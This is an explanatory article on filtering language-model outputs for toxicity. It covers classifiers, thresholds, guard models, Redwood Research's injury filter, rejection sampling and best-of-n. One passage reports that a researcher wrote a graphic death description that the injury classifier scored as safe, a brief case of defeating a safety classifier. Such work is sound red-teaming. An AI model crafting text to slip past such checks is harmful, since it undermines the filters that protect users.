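# Filtering language model outputs for toxicity: what it costs, what it removes, and how to build the constraint into the model

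## How a model's answers are sampled and where a toxicity constraint can act

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to generate text one small piece at a time. Much of the training text comes from the open web and includes insults, slurs and threats. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) point out in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* that such a model can produce toxic text even when the prompt is harmless. One remedy is to filter the output by drawing an answer from the model, scoring it for toxicity with a second program, and releasing it if the score is low enough or drawing again if it is not. How well this works and how many draws it takes depend mostly on how likely the model is to produce each possible answer and on how often the scoring program is wrong.

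### One prompt, many answers

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example that begins "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one of these at random, in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If it drew "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

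Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole sequence. "All the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and "all your" has 0.44 × 0.17, or about 0.07. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the general rule is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

One prompt therefore has an enormous number of possible answers, each with a small probability, and two runs seldom give the same text. Developers can use a setting called temperature to adjust how much the answers vary. When it is near zero, the model almost always outputs the most probable token, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more common.

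A complete answer drawn this way, before any filtering, is a *candidate*. The *base model* is the model that produces the candidates, whatever training its developer has already given it. (Textbooks often reserve the term for a model fresh from its first stage of training.)

Google's *Safety and content filters*, which documents the filters developers can switch on for its Gemini models, gives an example in which the developer instructs the model to be as mean as possible and the user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. Google prints two sample results, both with the filter at its strictest setting. In one, the answer received a harassment score of 0.716 and the filter blocked it. In the other, the answer scored 0.00026 and went through. Google does not say whether both results came from the same model version, so sampling may not explain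 the whole difference. But sampling alone can produce a difference like this, because the same prompt can yield both mild complaints and vile answers.

### What counts as toxic

Perspective API has been the standard tool for measuring toxicity for most of a decade. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the free scoring service in 2017 and is closing it at the end of 2026. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) adopted this definition for model-generated text, as earlier work had done.

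The stubbed toe example shows how awkward the definition is to apply. Five insults aimed at the universe are rude, but they are unlikely to drive anyone out of a conversation, least of all the person who asked for them. The public definition requires both rudeness and the likelihood that someone leaves, so by that definition the answer is not toxic. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found that Jigsaw's instructions to the people labelling its training data treated either condition as enough. A classifier trained on those labels could flag the answer for rudeness alone. Hartmann and colleagues also question whether toxicity drives people away, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

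Toxicity in this sense is also only one kind of harm. Politely worded instructions for making a poison would satisfy a toxicity constraint, and so would many stereotypes that show up only across thousands of answers.

Toxicity ratings depend a lot on who is judging. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that young adults, people who identify as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random online comment as toxic. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight identity groups, half from members of the group discussed and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, but for posts about Asian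 people they tended to miss harm that members recognised.

Context also affects whether a text is judged toxic. When Suvarna and colleagues surrounded posts with an invented conversation, some posts about Muslims, Black people and women went from benign to toxic, while labels for posts about other groups mostly changed from toxic to benign. Perspective scores a text without its context, so a list of insults gets the same score whether or not the prompt asked for insults to the universe.

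The judgement is still not arbitrary. The raters who judged the unmodified model's output for Welbl and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But a toxicity filter's error rate is always measured against a particular group of raters who saw a particular amount of context, and a different group would give a different rate.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

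A *toxicity classifier* gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely people are to judge it toxic. A text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be judged toxic than one that scores 0.5, but it isn't necessarily more severe. Google's filter reports severity separately, and it gave the blocked answer about the toe a severity of only 0.31.

The builder turns a score into a decision by picking a *threshold* and rejecting every candidate that scores above it. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* illustrates this with two emails that a spam detector scores at 0.99 and 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

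A *false positive* is a harmless candidate that the filter rejects, and a *false negative* is a toxic candidate that it lets through. Lowering the threshold catches more toxic text but also rejects more harmless text, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier.

Suppose the base model produces 1,000 candidates for the toe prompt, 200 of them toxic, and the classifier catches 90% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The filter then rejects 180 toxic and 40 harmless candidates and passes 780, of which 20 are toxic. The *acceptance rate*, the share of candidates that pass, is 78%. The *residual toxicity*, the share of released answers that are toxic, is 2.6%.

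If a blander prompt produces only 20 toxic candidates in 1,000, the same classifier and threshold reject 18 toxic candidates and 49 harmless ones. Because toxic text is rarer, nearly three quarters of what the filter removes is now harmless. False positives can also affect some groups more than others. Jurafsky and Martin note that toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English.

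The rarity of toxic text also affects what a score means. Welbl and colleagues describe Perspective's scores as calibrated, so a score of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance that the text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real stream of text. The objection is serious for anyone setting a threshold. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance on the balanced collection, then by Bayes' rule the chance is about 4.5% for the bland prompt, where 2% of candidates are toxic.

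### How far a constraint moves the model

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the usual measure of how much a constraint changes the answers users receive. It compares the distribution of released answers with the base model's distribution.

Answers to the toe prompt are harmless with probability 0.8 and toxic with probability 0.2. A perfect filter changes these probabilities to 1 and 0. The KL divergence measures the size of this change. For each outcome, the new probability is multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, and the results are added. The toxic outcome contributes nothing because its new probability is zero. The harmless outcome contributes 1 × ln(1/0.8), so the total is about 0.22 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

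A divergence of zero would mean that the filter had not changed the distribution of answers. If only one candidate in a hundred had been harmless, the same perfect filter would have produced a divergence of ln(100), or 4.6 nats. The more rarely the base model produces the kind of answer the builder wants, the larger the divergence.

Dividing answers only into toxic and harmless hides false positives, though. Suppose the harmless 0.8 consists of 0.5 in standard English and 0.3 in slang, and the filter rejects the slang along with the toxic answers. The probability of a harmless answer still rises from 0.8 to 1, so the two-outcome figure stays at 0.22 nats. Counting slang as a separate outcome gives ln(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats. The larger figure shows that the filter removed more than toxic answers, but not whether that loss matters.

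### Three places to act

The most direct way to apply a toxicity constraint is to check finished answers. The system draws a full answer to the toe prompt, scores it for toxicity, and draws again if the score is too high. Google's filter only does the check. When it blocks an answer, it clears the text and gives the model no feedback, so any retry is up to the developer. Welbl and colleagues automated the retry with a system that drew up to four candidates, stopped at the first that scored below 0.01, and released the lowest-scoring one if none did. This method only requires being able to run the model again, but each extra run takes more compute. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of ways to generate text from a trained model, separates methods that work token by token from methods that call the model many times, and identifies cost as a critical factor for the latter.

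A constraint can also act during generation. If the answer so far is "Universe, you absolute", the possible next tokens include "menace" and several obscenities. The system lowers the probability of tokens that tend to lead to toxic answers, which makes the output less toxic without a second attempt. Unfinished answers are hard to judge, so some systems train a *value function* to estimate the chance that the finished answer will pass. Welbl and colleagues tested an earlier technique, Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), which attaches a small toxicity detector to the model's internal activations and shifts them towards lower predicted toxicity, while keeping the KL divergence from the original predictions low. Saglam and Kalogerias adjust the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model rather than the token probabilities, in a few small steps, until the resulting answer scores below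 0.5.

Finally, the constraint can act during training, when the developer changes the model's weights to make vile answers to the toe prompt rare. In the preference alignment that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the training data would pair a funny complaint to the universe with an abusive one, and training would make the funny one more probable and the abusive one less so. Other training objectives penalise toxic answers more directly. Welbl and colleagues removed toxic documents from the training text before training new models on the rest. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents.

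They tried all three on the same model, so their results can be roughly compared. Each figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 short continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Where the constraint acts | Method tested by Welbl and colleagues | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Unmodified model | 87% | 44% |
| Finished candidates | Up to four draws | 31% | 5% |
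| During generation | PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Training | Strictest data filter | 41% | 17% |
| All three | Combined | 8% | 1% |

The filter did best of the single methods, even though it used a different classifier from the one that graded the results. Combining it with the strictest data filter gave 8% and 1%, and adding PPLM improved neither figure. The ranking may not generalize far, because the model was small by current standards, the continuations were only 20 tokens long, and both PPLM and data filtering are early examples of their kind.

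Filtering leaves the model unchanged but requires at least one generation and one scoring per query, and more whenever a candidate fails. Every released answer has passed the check, provided the system returns a refusal or some other fallback when nothing passes. Welbl and colleagues instead released the best candidate when all four failed, which gives up that assurance. Even with a fallback, toxic answers that the classifier misses still get through. After training, each query needs only one generation, but training only makes toxic answers rarer and doesn't guarantee that any single answer is non-toxic. Saglam and Kalogerias note that developers may also have to retrain whenever the model or the safety target changes. *Redwood Research's current project* describes the AI safety group's plan to use both methods, first filtering injuries out of generated fiction and then training a single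 model to behave like the filtered system.

On the toe prompt, where about eight candidates in ten pass, a filter needs little more than one draw per answer. On a prompt where one in a hundred passes, it needs about a hundred. We therefore need to know when filtering takes too much computation to be practical, and what can then replace it or make it more efficient.

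## Choosing a toxicity classifier and setting its threshold

The more often the filter rejects a candidate, the more draws an answer takes. The builder controls the rejection rate by choosing a classifier and a threshold, and these choices also determine how many toxic answers reach users.

### What there is to choose from

A small encoder is usually the classifier that needs the least computation. It is a neural network that reads a whole text at once and outputs a score instead of generating text. Developers take a network already trained on general text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on texts labelled toxic or harmless. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). On one A100 graphics processor, it took 26 to 73 milliseconds per text, depending on the text's length.

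A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and Shieldstral are examples that anyone can download. Most write their verdict token by token, which takes time. In the same speed test, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard needed 423 to 486 milliseconds, while the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma needed only 85 to 314 because its verdict is a single "yes" or "no".

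With a hosted moderation service, the builder sends each text to a company and gets scores back. OpenAI's service is free and covers thirteen categories of content. The builder needs no hardware to run the classifier, but the company decides when the classifier changes.

A large general-purpose model can also act as the judge. The builder writes instructions, adds the candidate and asks for a verdict. Changing the definition of toxicity then only means rewriting the instructions, but each verdict is expensive, especially if the model reasons at length first. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, found that the general-purpose model Qwen3.8-27B used about 14 times as much computation per text as their own guard, which reads the text once and outputs scores. (A probe on the base model's internal activations, as in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), can be cheaper still.)

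Training determines what a classifier detects, and guards are rarely trained to detect toxicity alone. Iris Content Guard scores fourteen kinds of harm, including biological weapons, fraud and privacy violations. The closest to toxicity is hate and harassment, but an answer can be rude enough to count as toxic without being hateful or harassing. Because each category has its own score, a builder can at least set a threshold on hate and harassment and ignore the rest, which isn't possible with a guard that gives a single verdict.

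The builder should also ask who labelled the training data. A panel of language models labelled much of the data for Iris Content Guard, and the panel's labels for answers matched the majority of three human annotators 83% of the time. The amount of data seems to matter less. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard with 0.8 billion parameters trained on about 585,000 answers. This guard roughly matched the best guards that score finished answers, including Shieldstral, whose developers used 54 million examples.

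### The closure of Perspective API

Until now, many builders and researchers would have used Perspective API by default. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the API's last day of service is December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw offers no help with migration.

Hartmann and colleagues studied how a decade of reliance on Perspective had affected research. They found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested it as a detector, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discourse, 29 used it to filter training text, and 18 were critiques.

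Jigsaw repeatedly retrained Perspective without letting users stay on an old version. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test prompts, with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The ranking of 37 language models on a public toxicity benchmark also changed. For the same reason, a filter with a threshold chosen in January may reject different candidates in June. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation didn't mention, so an insult at the end of a long answer would not have affected the score.

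Hartmann and colleagues advise new projects to use downloadable models with fixed versions. OpenAI's moderation service recreates the old dependence, they note, because the model behind its "latest" label can change. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, avoids that problem, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. Guard models that accept a written policy let the policy's writer define toxicity, but Hartmann and colleagues doubt that people track policy versions any better than Jigsaw tracked its model versions. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so anyone replacing Perspective in a running system can still compare a new classifier with it after the shutdown.

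They also describe a circular process in which researchers used Perspective to label training data, trained models on those labels and then graded the models with Perspective. Perspective made the same errors in grading as in labeling, so models scored well even when they reproduced its errors.

In an output filter the effect is even stronger. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates for the toe prompt, the filter released 780 answers, of which 20 were toxic. If the same classifier then grades those 780 answers at the same threshold, it will find no toxic ones, however bad it is, because it has already passed them all. A second classifier trained on the same labels is only a little better, because it is likely to miss many of the same toxic answers as the first. People should therefore grade the answers, or at least a classifier trained on independently labelled data.

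### Showing the classifier the prompt

Some answers are harmful only in context. *Redwood Research's current project* gives an example from a filter for injuries in fiction. The prompt has the narrator aim a gun at a man and pull the trigger, and the continuation is "It had the effect that you'd expect." That sentence doesn't mention an injury, so a classifier that sees only the answer has almost no chance of catching it.

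But a classifier that sees the prompt may base its verdict on the prompt instead of the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. A classifier trained on ordinary data got both answers right in only 13.9% of pairs. About 98% of the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first word, so it could do well by relying mostly on the prompt. Lenin and colleagues then trained it on another 106,043 answers designed to correct this and averaged the weights of the old and new versions. False positives fell by 38%.

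This fault is especially damaging in a filter that draws a new candidate after each rejection. If the score depends mostly on the prompt, all candidates for that prompt get about the same score. The filter then rejects all of them or accepts all of them, and drawing more doesn't help. Before using a guard, a builder can run the same test by collecting one harmless and one toxic candidate for each of a few hundred prompts and checking how often the guard tells them apart.

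For the same reason, a guard's results on prompts are a poor predictor of how well it will filter answers. In *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guards, PolyGuard-8B was among the most balanced on prompts, missing 9.6% of the unsafe ones and flagging 9.1% of the safe ones. In the comparison by Zaratiana and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard had the best average on prompts but ranked second to last of seven models on answers.

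### How often current classifiers are wrong

Older guards miss a lot of harmful content. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), the original Llama Guard missed 58% of harmful answers on average across five public test sets. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several guards and general-purpose models on the same items, half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. The six general-purpose models, all fairly small and no longer current, wrongly flagged a third of the harmless items on average. The newer gpt-5.4-mini did better, wrongly flagging 9.7% of the harmless items and missing 19.4% of the harmful ones.

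Those rates come from each model's default setting. For a filter, it is more useful to know how much a classifier catches once the builder has set the threshold. Ovalle and colleagues compared current models this way on 4,338 answers. For each model, they chose the threshold that caught the most harmful answers while flagging at most 5%, or 10%, of the safe ones. The table also gives each model's computation per text relative to Iris Content Guard.

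| Classifier | Kind | Compute | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Guard that outputs scores | 1.0 | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | Guard with a one-token verdict | 2.0 | 65.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | Guard with a short written verdict | 2.8 | 66.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Guard that reasons first | 3.0 | 35.4% | 67.4% |
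| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General model that reasons first | 5.3 | 31.0% | 78.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | General model that reasons first | 10.0 | 48.3% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General model that reasons first | 14.2 | 39.5% | 76.2% |

The models that reason first do badly at the 5% limit because their scores are hard to threshold. Such a model's score is the probability it gives to the word "unsafe" (or its equivalent) after it finishes reasoning. The reasoning has usually settled the verdict by then, so nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1. DeepSeek's ordinary verdict flags 12.8% of safe answers. To get that below 5%, the builder has to set the cutoff among the scores near 1, which lets through many harmful answers along with the safe ones.

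Iris Content Guard's lead is probably smaller than the table suggests. Ovalle and colleagues work for its developer, Reflection, and built the test themselves, with many borderline cases. On public test sets that they adjusted to fit their policy, the best reasoning model scored slightly higher than Iris, though at much greater cost.

Classifiers with similar detection rates can also have very different false-alarm rates. *Exstill* (2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter guard that detects harm about as well as the Qwen3Guard of the same size but has a false-alarm rate of 9.8%, less than half of Qwen3Guard's.

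### From error rates to residual toxicity

A builder can work out the residual toxicity from three numbers: the share of candidates that are toxic (t), the share of toxic candidates that the classifier passes, which is its false-negative rate (m), and the share of harmless candidates that it passes (h). Out of all candidates, a share t × m is toxic and passes, and a share (1 − t) × h is harmless and passes. Together these make up the acceptance rate:

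a = t × m + (1 − t) × h

The residual toxicity is the toxic part of what passes:

residual toxicity = (t × m) / a

A strict classifier might pass 0.1% of toxic candidates and 70% of harmless ones. If 2.4% of candidates are toxic, the acceptance rate is 0.024 × 0.001 + 0.976 × 0.7, or about 68%, and the residual toxicity is 0.000024 / 0.683, or about 0.0035%. With the same classifier and threshold, a prompt that yields 80% toxic candidates lowers the acceptance rate to about 14% and raises the residual toxicity about 160-fold, to 0.0008 / 0.1408, or about 0.57%.

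Odds make the pattern easier to see. Among released answers, the ratio of toxic to harmless is

t / (1 − t) × m / h.

The first factor describes the prompt and the second describes the classifier. Here m / h is 0.001 / 0.7, so the filter divides the odds of a toxic answer by 700 on any prompt where these error rates hold. If the odds start at 4 to 1, about one in 176 of the answers that pass the filter is still toxic. A single figure for residual toxicity therefore means little unless the reader knows the mix of prompts it was measured on.

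The ratio m / h also helps choose the threshold. At the 5% limit, Iris Content Guard misses 6.8% of harmful answers and passes 95% of safe ones, which divides the odds that an answer is harmful by 14. At the 10% limit, it misses 2.5% and passes 90%, which divides the odds by 36. The stricter threshold rejects another 5% of safe answers and lets through well under half as many harmful ones.

Iris Content Guard is meant for people who review conversation logs, and each false alarm takes up their time. In a filter that can draw again, a false alarm usually means only another draw, so the builder can tolerate more of them. Hu scores a classifier as (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate, where π is the share of harmful content, λ is how many false alarms one miss is worth, and a lower score is better. If 2.4% of the content is harmful and λ is 1, then by Hu's figures OLMo-2-7B scores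 better than Qwen2.5-32B because it raises fewer false alarms, even though it misses 54% of harmful items and Qwen misses 9%. With λ at 10, Qwen scores better. A builder who can easily redraw should use a high λ and hence a strict threshold.

The builder has to measure m and h on the system's own candidates, because published rates were measured on other texts. Hu found that all six general-purpose models were overconfident. Rescaling the scores with a single number, fitted on labelled examples, cut the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy by a factor of about three to six. Rescaling makes a threshold easier to interpret, but it doesn't change the ranking of candidates, so it can't help a classifier that ranks toxic candidates below harmless ones.

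### Redwood Research's injury filter

Redwood Research's project is the best-documented case of choosing a threshold for this kind of filter. Its constraint was on physical injury rather than toxicity, but the method carries over directly. The 2021 plan was to build the filter first and then distil it into a single model, because repeatedly running a generator and a classifier might take too much compute. The distillation would probably use reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward. The filtered system also had to stay good at writing fiction, so the target was for people to prefer its continuations to unfiltered ones about half the time.

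Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) report the filter's results in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. The generator, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on fan fiction, was given three sentences of a story and generated the next one. A continuation counted as a failure if it introduced a new injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or made an existing one worse.

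Injuries are rare in random excerpts, so the team searched for passages likely to contain them, such as those with the word "sliced" near a weapon and no mention of food. Contractors labelled 166,210 excerpts with their continuations for the first training set, and about 10% contained an injury. When a labeller was unsure, the team counted the example as an injury so the classifier would learn to be cautious. The classifier was a small encoder with 304 million parameters that read both the prompt and the continuation.

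Ziegler and colleagues first set thresholds by KL divergence. For a single prompt, a filter that passes a fraction p of candidates has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the base model. They allowed a divergence of 0.5, which corresponds to passing about 61% of candidates if every prompt has the same acceptance rate. An early check had found no significant loss of quality at that level. Fixing the divergence also let them compare classifiers. They trained 25 versions of each classifier and kept the one that missed the fewest injuries at that divergence.

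KL divergence can't show whether readers mind the change, so the team used human ratings for the final thresholds. Contractors compared pairs of unfiltered continuations of the same prompt and picked the better one. One set of ratings was enough to test every classifier and threshold, because the team could look up which of these continuations would have passed and how often they had won. They chose the lowest threshold at which they were still confident that the filtered continuations would win at least 48% of comparisons, where 50% means no change.

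The filter rejected anything that scored above the resulting thresholds, which were around 0.002. In a new test on 5,000 prompts, the filtered system won between 49.2% and 49.6% of comparisons, depending on the classifier. Its quality was nearly the same as the unfiltered generator's, even though it rejected about 30% of random candidates. Ziegler and colleagues caution that this may depend on the task. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so rejecting that many candidates does little harm, but this may not be true of a question with only a few good answers.

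In use, the filter rejected more, between 50% and 60% of the candidates it saw, because difficult prompts need more draws. Suppose that nine prompts in ten have an acceptance rate of 76% and the tenth has a rate of 10%. The average acceptance rate is about 69%, but getting one accepted answer for each of the ten prompts takes about 22 draws, ten of them for the tenth prompt, and 12 of the 22 are rejected.

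To measure reliability, contractors labelled 100,033 new continuations of random excerpts. Of these, 2,447 (2.4%) contained an injury, and the first classifier passed two of them. It also rejected 25.5% of the harmless ones. From these numbers, the formula gives a residual rate of 0.0028%. But the formula pools all continuations, so prompts with low acceptance rates contribute fewer accepted continuations, whereas in use every prompt gets an answer if possible. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each prompt by one over its acceptance rate, estimated from 100 further draws, which gave 0.003%. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two missed injuries, and its confidence interval runs from zero to 0.007%.

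The low figure also depends heavily on the prompts. The 2021 plan gives an early estimate that fewer than 1% of random fan fiction excerpts are at all likely to continue with an injury. If 80% of the continuations of a fight scene included an injury, the same error rates would leave injuries in about 0.4% of released answers.

The team also trained classifiers on examples that people had written to fool earlier versions. This made new failures harder to find on purpose but didn't measurably lower the failure rate on ordinary prompts. Four months after the paper, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team had aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and "fell well short of that target". Failures still turned up in random samples, and a colleague using the team's search tools needed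 about 40 minutes to write a description of a graphic death that the classifier scored as safe. The post says the original announcement was too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression, but it doesn't withdraw the measurements on ordinary prompts.

Ziegler and colleagues never trained the planned single model. They write that one could fine-tune the generator against the classifier if repeated sampling were too slow, but they were studying reliability rather than efficiency and stopped at the classifier. Their project therefore shows that a strict filter can preserve quality on an easy task, but not whether a single model could have learned to do the same.

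### When a candidate passes after many rejections

The 2021 plan also raises a problem with redrawing. If the classifier has rejected 99 candidates for a prompt and accepts the hundredth, it may be unusually likely to be wrong about the hundredth. A long run of rejections suggests that the prompt yields mostly bad candidates, and on such prompts a larger share of what passes is bad.

The strict classifier from the formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 99% of prompts are mild and produce 2.4% toxic candidates, while the other 1% are nasty and produce 80% toxic candidates. The filter rejects 32% of candidates for a mild prompt and 86% for a nasty one. About 1 in 21,000 answers accepted on the first draw is toxic. After five rejections, the chance that the prompt is nasty rises from 1% to about 60%, and about 1 in 740 answers accepted on the next draw is toxic. After ten rejections,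 the rate is about 1 in 180.

The plan suggests making the classifier more conservative as rejections accumulate. The builder could lower the threshold after every few failed draws, or stop early and return the fallback. Redwood kept the same threshold and returned an empty continuation after 100 failed draws. With the first classifier, this happened on 4 of the 5,000 test prompts.

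## Running the filter: retry until one passes, pick the best of n, or restrict the allowed outputs

Redwood's filter kept sampling until a candidate passed. A developer could instead sample a fixed number of candidates and return the least toxic one, or stop the model from generating certain strings. These procedures give users different answers even with the same base model and classifier.

### Retrying until a candidate passes

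*Rejection sampling* works as follows:

1. Draw a candidate from the base model.
2. Score it with the toxicity classifier.
3. If the score is no higher than the threshold, release the candidate.
4. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1, or return the fallback if the sampling budget has run out.

The draws have to be independent and varied. When the temperature is near zero, the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so redrawing is pointless.

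The released answers follow the base model's distribution conditioned on passing. For a prompt with acceptance rate a, every answer y that passes has probability

q(y | x) = p(y | x) / a,

and every answer that fails has probability zero. Passing answers therefore keep their relative frequencies. If the base model answers the toe prompt with jokes about furniture three times as often as with jokes about the dark, and all of them pass, users will see the same three-to-one ratio.

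Rejection sampling makes every released answer 1/a times as likely as before, where a is the acceptance rate, so its KL divergence from the base model for one prompt is ln(1/a). An acceptance rate of 0.61 gives about 0.5 nats, the divergence at which Ziegler and colleagues compared their classifiers, and a rate of 0.1 gives 2.3. Any other procedure that releases only passing answers has a larger divergence, equal to ln(1/a) plus its divergence from the base model's distribution conditioned on passing.

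The average divergence for a mix of prompts is the mean of −ln(a) over the prompts. Taking −ln of the average acceptance rate instead gives too low a figure. In the earlier example, nine prompts had an acceptance rate of 76% and the tenth had 10%. Their average divergence is 0.48 nats, but using the average rate of 69% would give 0.37.

Measuring a for every prompt takes a lot of work, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* how to estimate the KL divergence from the number of draws alone. If an answer took M draws, the builder adds up 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1). An answer that passed on the first draw contributes 0, and one that passed on the fourth contributes 1.83. The average of these sums over many answers is an unbiased estimate of the divergence, provided the system never runs out of budget.

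### Picking the best of n

*Best-of-n* doesn't need a threshold:

1. Draw n candidates from the base model.
2. Score all of them.
3. Release the one with the lowest toxicity score.

Beirami and colleagues derive the exact distribution for the case where no two answers have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh candidate scores at least as high for toxicity as y, and G(y) the probability that it scores strictly higher. Then best-of-n releases y with probability

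F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that none of the n candidates scores lower than y. The second is the chance that all of them score higher, in which case y isn't among them.

Best-of-n quickly shifts the output toward low-scoring answers as n grows. The lowest-scoring tenth of the base model's answers makes up 34% of what best-of-4 releases and 81% of what best-of-16 releases. With a threshold of 0.5, by contrast, candidates scoring 0.01 and 0.1 both pass, and neither is preferred.

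That is a drawback when low scores reflect a text's subject rather than its tone. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.80 to a generated sentence recommending a capital city for "a gay and lesbian weekend break". Even with a threshold lenient enough to pass such sentences, best-of-n will tend to pick a travel tip that doesn't mention gay people.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, a formula many papers have stated as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. However large n is, the good output's probability can at most double, so the divergence never exceeds ln(2), or 0.69 nats.

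| n | Upper bound (nats) | Exact value for the two-output model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |

The formula assumes that each extra candidate offers a new chance of a better score. With a pass/fail score, extra candidates change nothing once one has passed. The formula is close to the true value when the base model gives each answer a tiny probability, as with long and varied text. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers take up most of the probability, Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was already far from the true value at around n = 20.

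They also found that best-of-n scores higher than rejection sampling for the same KL divergence, but lower for the same amount of computation. At 0.64 nats, for example, best-of-4 beats a random candidate's score up to 80% of the time. Rejection sampling with the same divergence accepts 53% of candidates and wins 74% of the time, but it averages 1.9 draws instead of four. A toxicity filter usually only needs an answer that passes, which favours rejection sampling.

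Best-of-n can still remove a lot of toxicity. In a test in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025), it cut the probability of toxic output from 37.25% to 2.75%. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, rose from 12.2 to 15.5, which suggests the text became somewhat less natural.

### When nothing passes

The retry system that Welbl and colleagues tested is a common hybrid of the two procedures. It releases the first candidate that passes or, if all n fail, the one with the lowest score. If the acceptance rate is a, the user gets an answer from the conditioned distribution with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ and a rejected candidate otherwise. The system is therefore most likely to release a rejected candidate on the prompts where filtering is most needed. With four draws, about 1 answer in 400 is a rejected candidate when 78% of candidates pass,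 as on the toe prompt, but 55% of answers are when only 14% pass.

Releasing the lowest-scoring candidate when none passes is easier to defend if the threshold is very strict. Welbl and colleagues rejected anything above 0.01, so many of their rejected candidates were probably harmless. A builder could use a strict threshold for the first tries, then release the lowest-scoring candidate only if it falls below a second, looser threshold.

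A refusal is safer because people can check its wording in advance. But if the classifier wrongly rejects several harmless answers about, say, a gay wedding, the user will get a refusal to an ordinary question.

A canned reply such as "Let's talk about something else" is equally safe and less abrupt, but it can make a system look better in tests than it is. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA* that GenericBot, a program that replies "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement, scored 70% on whether its replies made sense, higher than some large dialogue models. A builder should therefore count fallbacks separately when measuring quality.

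The system can also rewrite a rejected candidate, either by asking a language model to remove the abuse or by replacing individual words. This can change the meaning. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) illustrates its method with a sentence that calls a man full of shit and becomes "He's full time employed". The classifier also has to check the rewrite, and the system needs another fallback in case the rewrite fails.

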